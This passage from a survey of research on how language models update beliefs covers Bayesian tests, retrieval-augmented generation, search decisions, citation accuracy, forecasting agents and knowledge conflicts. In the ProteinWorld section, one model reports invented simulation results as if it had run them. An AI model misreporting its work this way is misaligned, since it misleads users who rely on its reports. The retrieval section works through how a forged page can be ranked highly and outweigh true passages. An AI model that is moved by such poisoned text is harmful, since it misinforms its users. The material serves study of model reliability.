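The position of the tail doesn't affect the final figure, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. To predict the sixth flip, the reasoner applies the formula from the previous section and averages over the two hypotheses: 0.724 × 0.8 + 0.276 × 0.5 ≈ 0.717. Experiments can test whether language models come close to these numbers.

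### Measurements against Bayes' rule

An early test used the martingale property. Imagined data contain no new information, so on average they should not change a prediction. With this coin, suppose the reasoner imagines the sixth flip and then predicts the seventh. The probability of heads is 0.742 after an imagined head and 0.654 after an imagined tail. Weighted by how likely each imagined result is, these average 0.717, the same as before. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) shows that a Bayesian reasoner must have this property whenever the order of the data is irrelevant. The paper gives the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the rest. Without the property, the company's conclusion could depend on which patient the model fills in first.

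Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. After reading 50 coin flips, most models kept the property while generating 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations became more frequent when the models generated 100 more flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly broke the property. In a version written as text about symptoms and disease, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated from the Bayesian reference.

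From this, Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian. The models they tested are now old, and the conclusion is somewhat too strong. Only a reasoner who is sure that the order of the observations is irrelevant needs the martingale property. A reasoner who thinks the coin might be swapped halfway through can violate it and still follow Bayes' rule.

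Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, studied how models update when the process producing the data changes halfway. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, sequences of 100 observations. In one task a loaded die switched its favoured face after the 50th roll, and in another the mean of a bell curve moved from 2 to −2. They then compared each model's predictions with those of a formula that raises the old probabilities to the power γ, and rescales them to add up to one, before including each new observation. When γ is 1, old evidence keeps its full weight. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model on both tasks, so the models gave older evidence less weight. The instruction-tuned versions discounted it more than the base versions did.

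Discounting older evidence makes the order of observations matter. With γ = 0.8, four heads and a tail would give the biased coin a probability of 0.73 if the tail came first and 0.55 if it came last. This is a mistake if the coin never changes, but it helps with a die that changes halfway, and an ideal reasoner who expected such changes would also discount older evidence. Since Zhang and colleagues fitted γ to sequences with a change in the middle, their result does not establish that models discount evidence when they shouldn't.

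*BayesBench*, by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), includes a task in which models see flips of a coin with a constant bias and predict the next one. It tested seven models, Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion, on 100 flips at each of three biases. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the ideal predicted probability of heads on the next flip, after n heads in t flips, is (1 + n) / (2 + t). After 75 heads in 100 flips, that is 74.5%. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But small models often stayed too close to 50%, while large ones often overshot towards 0 or 100%. Small models also gave visibly different predictions depending on whether the flips arrived in one message or one at a time.

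The overshooting may come partly from the prompt, which is worded "Predict the next flip" and lists heads and tails as options. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single prediction is always heads, so a model that assigns heads a 95% probability may be choosing an answer rather than estimating the chance of heads.

Another task in *BayesBench* partly avoids this ambiguity by asking separately about the hidden cause and the outcome. The model sees up to 50 film ratings, with the titles removed, and has to infer which of four types of viewer gave them and predict how that viewer would rate another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, p(h | c), but did not reliably turn this into better predictions of the rating, p(y | c). The gap between the models and the Bayesian reference is somewhat exaggerated, because the models received only each type's average rating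 for a film, while the reference used the full distribution of ratings.

### Internal estimates and stated ones

A model's answer may also leave out information it has already computed. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) investigated this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played games in which a player has to infer something hidden: an opponent's strategy in a repeated two-choice game, the other players' cards in a simplified form of poker, or the identity of an impostor in a word game. To measure a model's internal estimate of the hidden fact, they trained a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts the fact from the model's activations just before it chooses a move. They also asked the model directly for the hidden fact.

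Sobotka and colleagues compared the change in the model's estimate after each observation with the change that Bayes' rule requires, across 800 repeated games, 2,000 poker hands and 1,168 word games. They measured these changes in the logarithm of the odds, which each head in the coin example should raise by ln 1.6, or about 0.47. In the early rounds, the internal updates followed the rule much more closely than the stated ones, but both then became worse. The correlation between the internal updates and the ideal ones fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated games and by turn 3 of the poker and word games. In the repeated games, Llama's internal updates were about the right size at first but later too small, so it reacted less and less to new evidence.

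A probe may find information that the model never uses. Sobotka and colleagues showed that this happens in the repeated games. They calculated the best move given the decoded estimate, and it would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Under the working definition of belief as what a model states or acts on, such an estimate is not yet a belief, though the model could have used it to form a better one.

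### Training a better updater

The transformer architecture allows precise updating. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on problems that had known exact posteriors and answers that could not be memorised. The networks came within about a thousandth of a bit of the correct posterior. Networks of the same capacity without attention had errors orders of magnitude larger.

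General-purpose models can also improve with the right training. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B on a five-round task. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred. Earlier researchers had trained one version on the flights users preferred and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which is sometimes wrong because it has to infer the user's tastes from a few choices. Yet the version trained on those recommendations agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' actual preferences. The original model was close to the one-third expected by chance.

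A likely reason is that the correct answer often depends on tastes the user has not yet revealed, while the Bayesian guess depends only on the evidence so far, so training on it teaches the model how to use that evidence. The weights stayed fixed during the test. As with the networks of 2001, training had improved how the model learned, and the context supplied the information about each user.

### Reasoning and running code

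Zhang and colleagues and *BayesBench* read probabilities directly from the model's next token, before it could write out any reasoning. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) measured how much this affects updating.

They first used Dutch books to check whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair by the bettor's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives one candidate a 60% chance of winning and the only rival 50% should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first candidate wins, and 50 cents for the same ticket on the rival. They would spend $1.10 and get back $1 whoever won. The test had 30 scenarios based on real forecasting questions. Ten paired an event with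 its opposite, ten used a series of thresholds, and ten put the same question in two wordings.

The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. When each question came in a separate conversation, they broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini put the chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 at 35%, and the chance of neither at 88%. It also gave Russia an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of the Donbass but a 60% chance of controlling at least 70%, which is impossible because the first implies the second. When the questions came in a single conversation, Gemini's violations fell to 10% of the scenarios, and Gemma's to one in 30.

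This contrast arises partly because the models drew their answers with some randomness and Filbry and colleagues counted any discrepancy, however small, so the same question asked twice could fail. Within one conversation, a model can look at its earlier answer of 35% and subtract it from 100%. The result is therefore consistent with Smolin and Wilder's finding that strong models have beliefs that persist across phrasings. Their method tested how well those beliefs ranked the answers, and a ranking can stay the same even if the exact figures vary. But a model's estimates in separate conversations may contradict each other unless software carries the first one over. For this reason, Filbry and colleagues recommend that systems for scientific work keep an explicit record of their probabilities.

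They used two games to test updating itself. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions, and they ran it with 40 animals. No one can say exactly how likely an otter is to produce a given set of answers, so they built the reference from the model's own judgments. They asked the model how well each animal fits each single answer, combined these figures by Bayes' rule, and compared the result with the model's judgment of how well the animal fits all the answers together.

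In ProteinWorld, the model has to identify a protein by choosing experiments and reading the results. A language model invented the proteins' names and properties and the experiments, so nothing in the tested models' training favoured one answer. The prompt gave all the relevant probabilities. There were five worlds, each with eight proteins and six experiments. Every protein was the correct answer once, giving 40 runs of six experiments each.

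Five open models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two sizes of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6 35B) played both games without reasoning. All of them moved far from the correct posterior after a few results. By the end, they gave the true answer, on average, a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal player that chose its own experiments would have.

One case from a smaller version of ProteinWorld shows the typical error. There are four equally likely proteins, and an experiment measures one property as −1.4657. This result has a probability density of about 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and practically zero for the other two. The posterior for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or about 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B chose the right protein and ruled out the right two, but gave Xylocorein only 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. With reasoning, it wrote out the same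 calculation and got 0.967.

The three newer models, which also played with reasoning switched on, generally followed this pattern. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, they came very close to the exact posterior regardless of the number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B found the protein as well as the ideal player did. In 20 Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld were arithmetic errors or cases where the model ran out of room before finishing. The models also often wasted thousands of tokens checking an answer that was already correct.

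Filbry and colleagues then made the properties depend on each other so that no formula gives the posterior. The usual solution is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many random examples from each hypothesis and averages how well they predict the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning but no tools, set up the problem correctly and named this method, but then reported invented results as if it had run a simulation. When told not to simulate, it oversimplified the problem and ruled out two proteins whose combined probability should have been 42%. Given a Python environment, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples per protein.

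| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The zeros are worse than they look, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence comes later. Across all 40 runs of the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors fell close to zero when it had access to code. Not every model invented results. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it could not run code and went straight to an approximation. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so the newest models may well do better without tools.

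The prompt already contained all the information about the proteins needed for the posterior, and the Python environment just helped the model calculate it. Only the experiments tested the model's beliefs, since any result could have lowered the probability of the protein it rated most likely.

These results also change what the software around a model has to do. An earlier system, BED-LLM, kept the probabilities in outside software and used the model only for single judgments, such as whether an otter swims. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt it and compared it with newer reasoning models that did the whole job in context. The reasoning models guessed the animal about as often as the rebuilt system, and sometimes more often.

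### When nobody supplies the hypotheses

In ProteinWorld, the prompt lists every possible protein and gives the probability of each result for each one. The model only has to do the calculation, though this is sometimes difficult. The coin and film-rating tasks are similar. Outside such tasks, a model has to generate the possible explanations itself and assess how well each one accounts for the evidence.

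Even perfect updating cannot lead a reasoner to the truth if the true hypothesis is not among those it considers. Suppose the coin from the earlier example lands heads only 20% of the time, but the reasoner considers only the fair coin and the one that favours heads. After 20 heads in 100 flips, the reasoner applies Bayes' rule correctly and becomes practically certain that the coin is fair, even though it isn't. Xie and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that the right concept is among those in the training data.

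In 20 Questions, strict Bayesian updating would give any animal missing from the first list a probability of zero for the rest of the game. Filbry and colleagues therefore had to break Bayes' rule deliberately, by letting the model add new animals after every answer. This makes 20 Questions the more realistic of their two games, but its reference posterior comes from the model's own judgments. A model that consistently classified whales as fish would pass the consistency test but lose the game whenever the animal was a whale.

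The evidence in these tasks is also simpler than most. A model that reads a news report about a new prime minister, by contrast, has to estimate for itself how often such a report would appear if it were false, and its weights may favour the old name.

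## How retrieval brings outside documents into an answer

In most of the examples so far, somebody had already put the evidence in the model's context. A user pasted in the report about Andy Burnham, and the ProteinWorld prompt listed every protein. With retrieval, software looks for relevant documents and adds them to the context before the model answers.

### From a question to a cited answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the standard method, usually shortened to RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Before anyone asked a question, they cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, used a small neural network called the document encoder to turn each passage into a vector, and stored the vectors in an index.

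When a question arrives, a second network, the query encoder, turns it into a vector of the same length. The software multiplies this vector with a passage's vector, number by number, and adds up the results. The total is high when the question and the passage are about similar things, even if they share few words, so "Who runs the British government?" can match a passage about the prime minister. The software keeps the few passages with the highest scores and converts the scores into weights:

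p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

Here x is the question, z is a passage, and q(x) and d(z) are their vectors. If one of two passages scores 0.85 higher than the other, their weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

Next, a language model reads the question together with one passage at a time and gives each possible answer y a probability. Lewis and colleagues used BART, a model with 400 million weights. The system then averages over the passages:

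p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 after reading the first passage and 0.2 after reading the second. The answer's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

This has the same form as the Bayesian average over hypotheses in the previous section, but p(z | x) measures how relevant a passage is to the question, not how likely the passage is to be true. It depends only on the wording of the question and the passage, so a passage that names the wrong prime minister can score as high as one that names the right one.

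Retrieved text also does not replace what the model learned in training. Another version of the system repeats the averaging for every token, so an answer can combine several passages. When it wrote about Ernest Hemingway, one passage was weighted heavily at the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but after the first word the passages were weighted about equally, because BART could complete the title unaided. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, when no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. Its overall score was 44.5%, compared with 34.5% for T5, a model with 11 billion parameters that answered without retrieving documents.

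Lewis and colleagues also showed that replacing the index updates the system's knowledge without changing the weights. But the index itself can go out of date. One built from Wikipedia in December 2018 would still return passages naming Theresa May as British prime minister.

Current systems usually put all the selected passages into the context together, and the model's attention, rather than an explicit formula, determines how much each one counts. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models favour passages that closely resemble the question and are less faithful to long contexts. To get citations, a developer can number the passages and instruct the model to write the relevant number after each claim, and the software then turns that number into a link. The model generates these numbers as it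 does the rest of the answer, and nothing in this process checks that the cited passage supports the claim.

### Searching more than once

A single lookup uses the question as the user typed it, and the system cannot search again if the lookup returns the wrong passages. A search agent can run several queries and use the results of one to write the next. For example, if a user asks which constituency the newest British prime minister represents, the agent can first search for the prime minister's name and then use it in a second query.

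Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, built a simple agent of this kind. At each step, the model writes down its reasoning, then either queries a search engine, opens pages from the results to read the full text, or gives its final answer. The search engine returns ten results, each with a title, an address and a short extract. The standard limit was five searches and five page visits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.9 searches and 1.3 visits per question. Every model searched more often than it opened a page, so much of the evidence came from the short extracts.

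More searches usually helped. DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode answered 48.5% of questions correctly with a limit of one search and 84.5% with a limit of five. Part of this gain is unrelated to better queries, because some open models failed the task by breaking the one-search limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 53.5% with a limit of one to 82% with a limit of five, then fell to 67% with a limit of seven.

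An agent can also keep searching in the wrong direction. *CocoonBench* (2026) tests agents on questions whose evidence is spread across languages. Telling the agent which language to start in raised accuracy slightly, but 34.3% of the errors then involved searches in the wrong language, about twice the share under the other prompts (16.7% and 14.4%). Some agents found the evidence and still missed the answer. In 48% of those failures, the evidence was in a page the agent had fetched.

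### Deciding whether to search

Many assistants let the model decide whether to search. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides this decision into need, utility and cost. A model needs a search if its answer without one would not be good enough. The utility of the search is the answer's score with it minus the score without it, which can be negative. A search is worthwhile if its expected utility is greater than its cost.

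Researchers had models describe 500 people, places and other subjects from real chat logs. Each model answered once without search, once when required to search and once when free to choose whether to search. Another model then scored the factual accuracy of the answers from 0 to 1.

| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
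| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the subjects, but its choices about when to search produced no net gain. Mistral never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score by 0.13. The last column sets the target somewhat too high because it takes the better of two answers after the fact, and one may be better by luck.

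Search improved 44% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers where the model had scored low or middling without help, but it made 32% worse where the model had already scored high. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' activations, and for most of the open models it predicted whether a model needed to search better than the model's own statements did. Predicting whether searching would help was much harder, since that depends on what the search engine will return.

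A model may fail to search even when its activations indicate that it needs to. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small models 817 factual questions ten times each without tools, and counted a search as necessary if a model failed at least once. The models' decisions about whether to search did not match this need on 31 to 42% of the questions. Probes could often detect the need from the activations, though less well for factual questions than for arithmetic. In most of the mismatches, the model's action differed from the need the probe detected. These models had only 3 to 8 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

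Commercial products also vary in when they search. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions, though it got 38 of those 39 right. On the 152 where it did not search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, although its search tool could have supplied the information. The prompt had told it to search only for current or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of an error in the test software, so comparing it with Mistral Small is not entirely fair.

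The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 98 to 99% of the news questions that contained a year or a word such as "recent", but for only 77 to 82% of the rest. A question such as "Who is the prime minister?" contains no such cue, although its answer can change overnight.

The opposite mistake is to search when no page could help. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer. One of these asked how many eggs tigers lay, and another asked for the capital of Georgia without specifying the country or the American state. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But with search, models correctly declined to answer the other questions only 47.7% of the time, down from 54.7%.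 They declined more often when the search results contained evidence that a question had no answer.

*SAAS* (2026) traces unnecessary searching to training. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model isn't penalized for unnecessary searches and learns to search by default. In the paper's experiment, the rate at which the model kept searching after it had enough information approached 50% during training.

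### Accuracy with and without search

Search makes the largest difference for events after a model's cutoff. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan gave the same models 200 questions about news from November and December 2025, first without internet access and then with up to five searches.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
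| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% |

The weights were the same with and without search, so the retrieved text and the extra steps account for the difference in scores. Models scored above zero without search because some answers can be guessed. For example, several models correctly guessed that the CIA had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock, because the agency has a long history of covert operations abroad.

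The surrounding software also matters a lot. GPT-5.2 reached 90% with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40% with Anthropic's. The companies do not disclose enough about these services to explain the difference. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its search requests in the wrong format in 44% of cases, so its low score is a poor measure of how well it uses evidence.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a similar effect with five-option questions on breaking news. The chatbots answered 89 to 97% of the questions correctly with search and about 57% without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing alone.

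Search helps less when the model's weights already contain most of what a question requires. In the test by Wu and colleagues, requiring GPT-5.5 to search raised its score by only 0.01. GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose from 24.8% to 30.7% with search. Their successors have later training cutoffs, but that only changes which events are too recent to be in the weights.

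*LiveNewsBench* draws its questions from reports by about 100 reputable outlets, and its instructions for writing them rule out answers that might change. The results therefore show that agents can find a settled fact in the news, but they show less about whether an agent would notice that an old page names a prime minister who has since left office.

### Whether the citations support the claims

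A citation lets the reader check an answer only if the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) examined research reports that 14 models had written using web search. For each citation, software tested whether the link worked, and another model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific claim. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

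Raising the search limit from 2 tool calls to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different sources when they have to combine many of them.

Their scoring was strict because they applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, while the best system on another benchmark reached only 65% for citation quality. The test method evidently matters as much as the model, and no single percentage describes how reliable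 AI citations are.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for where the errors arise. They studied three open systems that divide research among several agents, and compared each agent's output with the material it received. The agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes, with an error rate of 0.9% in one system. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a query at once made mistakes in 62% of its sentences.

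In AI-Q's finished reports, 84.7% of the errors came from the main agent, which assembles the text. About 31% of these were statements that its material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as a true statement that had lost its reference. An unsupported citation therefore often means that the source of a belief was recorded wrongly, and the belief itself may be correct. Telling the main agent to avoid uncited material and giving it original extracts instead of another agent's notes raised the share of properly supported claims by about 5%.

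### Revising a forecast search by search

These studies mostly score the final answer. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, April 2026), also makes intermediate beliefs visible by requiring the model to write one down at every step. The system estimates the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. Each written belief consists of that probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. In each of up to ten steps, the model revises its belief and chooses an action, such as searching, opening a page, looking up data or submitting its forecast. The software adds the result to the context. The system then averages the forecasts from five independent runs.

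One forecasting question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. In one run, the model began with a probability of 0.50 and dropped to 0.05 after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 0.65 after learning that President Trump had signed an order and that Google Maps had changed its label. Several more searches did not settle the question. At the last step, the model concluded from its earlier findings that WorldAtlas used fixed images, which such sites take years to update, and it submitted 0.28. The other four runs did not account for this, and the average forecast was 0.57, above one half even though the name did not appear in time.

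For the main test, Murphy used 400 questions from late October and early November 2025, after the models' stated cutoffs. Half came from prediction markets and half from data series such as share prices. The answers were already online by the time of the test, so filters removed later material from the search results. Another model checked the remaining results and found later material in 1.5% of them.

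The score, called the Brier Index, is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50. The system scored 73.3 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, significantly higher in statistical terms than the 69.9 scored by a baseline that used only market prices and historical frequencies.

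Murphy also tried updating the probability with an explicit version of Bayes' rule. After each search, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, r(1), and if it were not, r(0). The software then changed the logarithm of the odds by

α × ln[(r(1) + 0.5) / (r(0) + 0.5)]

The factor α is below 1 because successive searches often find the same evidence, which the formula would otherwise count several times. With ratings of 8 and 2, a probability of 50% would rise to 77% if α were 1, but only to about 61% if α were 0.35, the value that worked best.

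On 80 questions with the same search results, the model's own written updates scored higher (70.38) than the best explicit version (65.73), even though the explicit version had an advantage because Murphy had chosen α using those same questions. The weakness is probably the ratings, which are a crude substitute for the probability of finding a particular text. In ProteinWorld, where the prompt supplied the probabilities, following Bayes' rule exactly was the right method.

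Several other comparisons were inconclusive. The system scored 1.4 points higher than Grok 4.20 on the half of the questions that Grok had answered, but chance could explain the gap. On market questions alone, it did not clearly beat the market-price baseline. Writing down a belief added 3 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 with Gemini 3 Flash, but none with GPT-5.4, and Murphy does not know why. On 92 questions, keeping only the latest belief and search result in the context scored 2.4 points higher than keeping the whole history, but chance could explain that gap too.

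### A retrieved page is testimony

All these systems retrieve testimony, which is only as reliable as its author. Retrieving it doesn't by itself test a model's beliefs. Basic RAG retrieves passages before the model has given any answer, so there is no stated belief for them to contradict. When a system looks up an answer it has already given, as with the government page on Burnham, it is still checking one account against another. Running a program or taking a measurement, by contrast, produces a result that nobody wrote in advance.

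Sometimes retrieval supplies wrong information about something the model learned correctly in training. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case in which a model could state an identifier correctly from memory, but a search returned a different value. A second agent used the wrong value in a calculation, so the final answer was wrong. On obscure historical questions, a search might find nothing, and the system would return an empty answer where the model alone might have answered correctly.

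Outdated pages cause a similar problem. A June 2026 profile of Keir Starmer was accurate when published and closely matches a question about the prime minister. The relevance score in basic RAG doesn't account for the date, so either the software has to filter by date or the model has to detect that the page is old.

Someone can also get a false page retrieved by wording it like the questions people ask. Suppose a forged page joins the two passages in the earlier example and has the same relevance score as the better one. The forgery and the better passage then each get a weight of 0.41, and the other passage gets 0.18. If the model gives the true answer a probability of only 0.05 after reading the forgery, the overall probability of the true answer falls from 0.69 to 0.43. A second copy would lower it to 0.32, although the copy contains no new evidence.

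## When retrieved evidence contradicts what the model learned

A retrieved document can contradict what a model learned in training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and either source may be right. A model that learned that Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister should change its answer when it reads a news report about Andy Burnham's first day in the job, but it should still answer that Paris is the capital of France when it reads a forged page that names Lyon.

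### How researchers measure the outcome

In the basic experiment, researchers first ask the model a question without any documents, to find out what it answers from its weights alone. They then ask it again with a document that supports a different answer, and count how often the model gives the document's answer, its earlier answer, or neither.

Models tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) therefore counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it under several wordings of the question and rejected the alternative. Scoring can go wrong too, because many researchers use another language model as the judge, and that model also learned answers in training. In one case, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and a model reported this, as the task required. GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the reply wrong because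 the advice was dangerous.

Following retrieved documents helps a model when they are true and hurts it when they are false. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two cases separately. Its "stubborn rate" is the share of correct answers that a model keeps after reading a false passage, and its "persuasion rate" is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after reading a true one. A good model would score high on both. On factual questions, six models averaged a stubborn rate of 13.4% and a persuasion rate of 81.0% across ten languages, so they gave up correct answers about as readily as they corrected wrong ones. These results somewhat exaggerate how easily false passages mislead the models, because the prompt told them to answer from the passage and the experimenters had switched off reasoning.

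*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts only a changed answer as a success when a claim concerns an event after the model's cutoff.

### What a careful reader would do

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging these results. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 99 to 1 against a claim, and a source is 90 times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. A source that is right nine times out of ten could reach that ratio if its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, because it would then give each wrong answer only 1% of the time.

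| Evidence | Odds for the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/99 ≈ 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One source | 90/99 ≈ 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Two independent sources | 90 × 90/99 ≈ 82 | 0.99 |
| One source and a copy of it | 90/99 ≈ 0.91 | 0.48 |

Against such long odds, one good source leaves the reader undecided, and it takes a second, independent one to settle the matter.

Starting odds of 99 to 1 are reasonable for a fact that does not change, such as the director of a famous film, but much too high for the holder of a political office. Burnham is the seventh British prime minister in ten years. At that rate of six changes a decade, there is about a 45% chance that the prime minister at a model's cutoff will have left office a year later. If Burnham had a one in five chance of being the successor, his starting probability would be 9%, and the same single source would raise it to 90%. A careful reader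 would therefore accept one decent report of a new prime minister but ask for a second before accepting a new director for an old film.

### Why the early results disagreed

Two early studies got seemingly opposite results on whether models follow a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre et al., 2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Jian Xie et al., 2024) used fluent passages written to support a different answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

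*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the documents. If someone replaces "Paris" with "Oslo" in a passage about the French capital, the passage may still mention the Seine and the Louvre, whereas a passage written about Oslo from the start would not. This is plausible, and a careful reader would also give less weight to a muddled document. But the two studies also used different models, and Jeripity Venkata's experiments did not vary document quality.

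Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, came closer to testing this explanation. They gave 31 models a false statement, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. When they replaced the statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, every model became more likely to give the false answer, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. The passage's content may not account for all of this increase. With Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In several newer models, the same kind of filler lowered that share.

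Jeripity Venkata argues more broadly that researchers had been comparing three different situations, or "regimes". In the first, a model is given a single document, and the document's quality matters most. In the second, the model has already given its own answer before it receives the document, and the outcome depends mainly on how well it has learned the fact. In the third, the model is told which source to use, and this instruction outweighs everything else.

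To test this, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions about facts such as the directors of films, each with one sentence that gave a false answer. The third situation used 100 of these questions. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
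| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When the instructions told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time.

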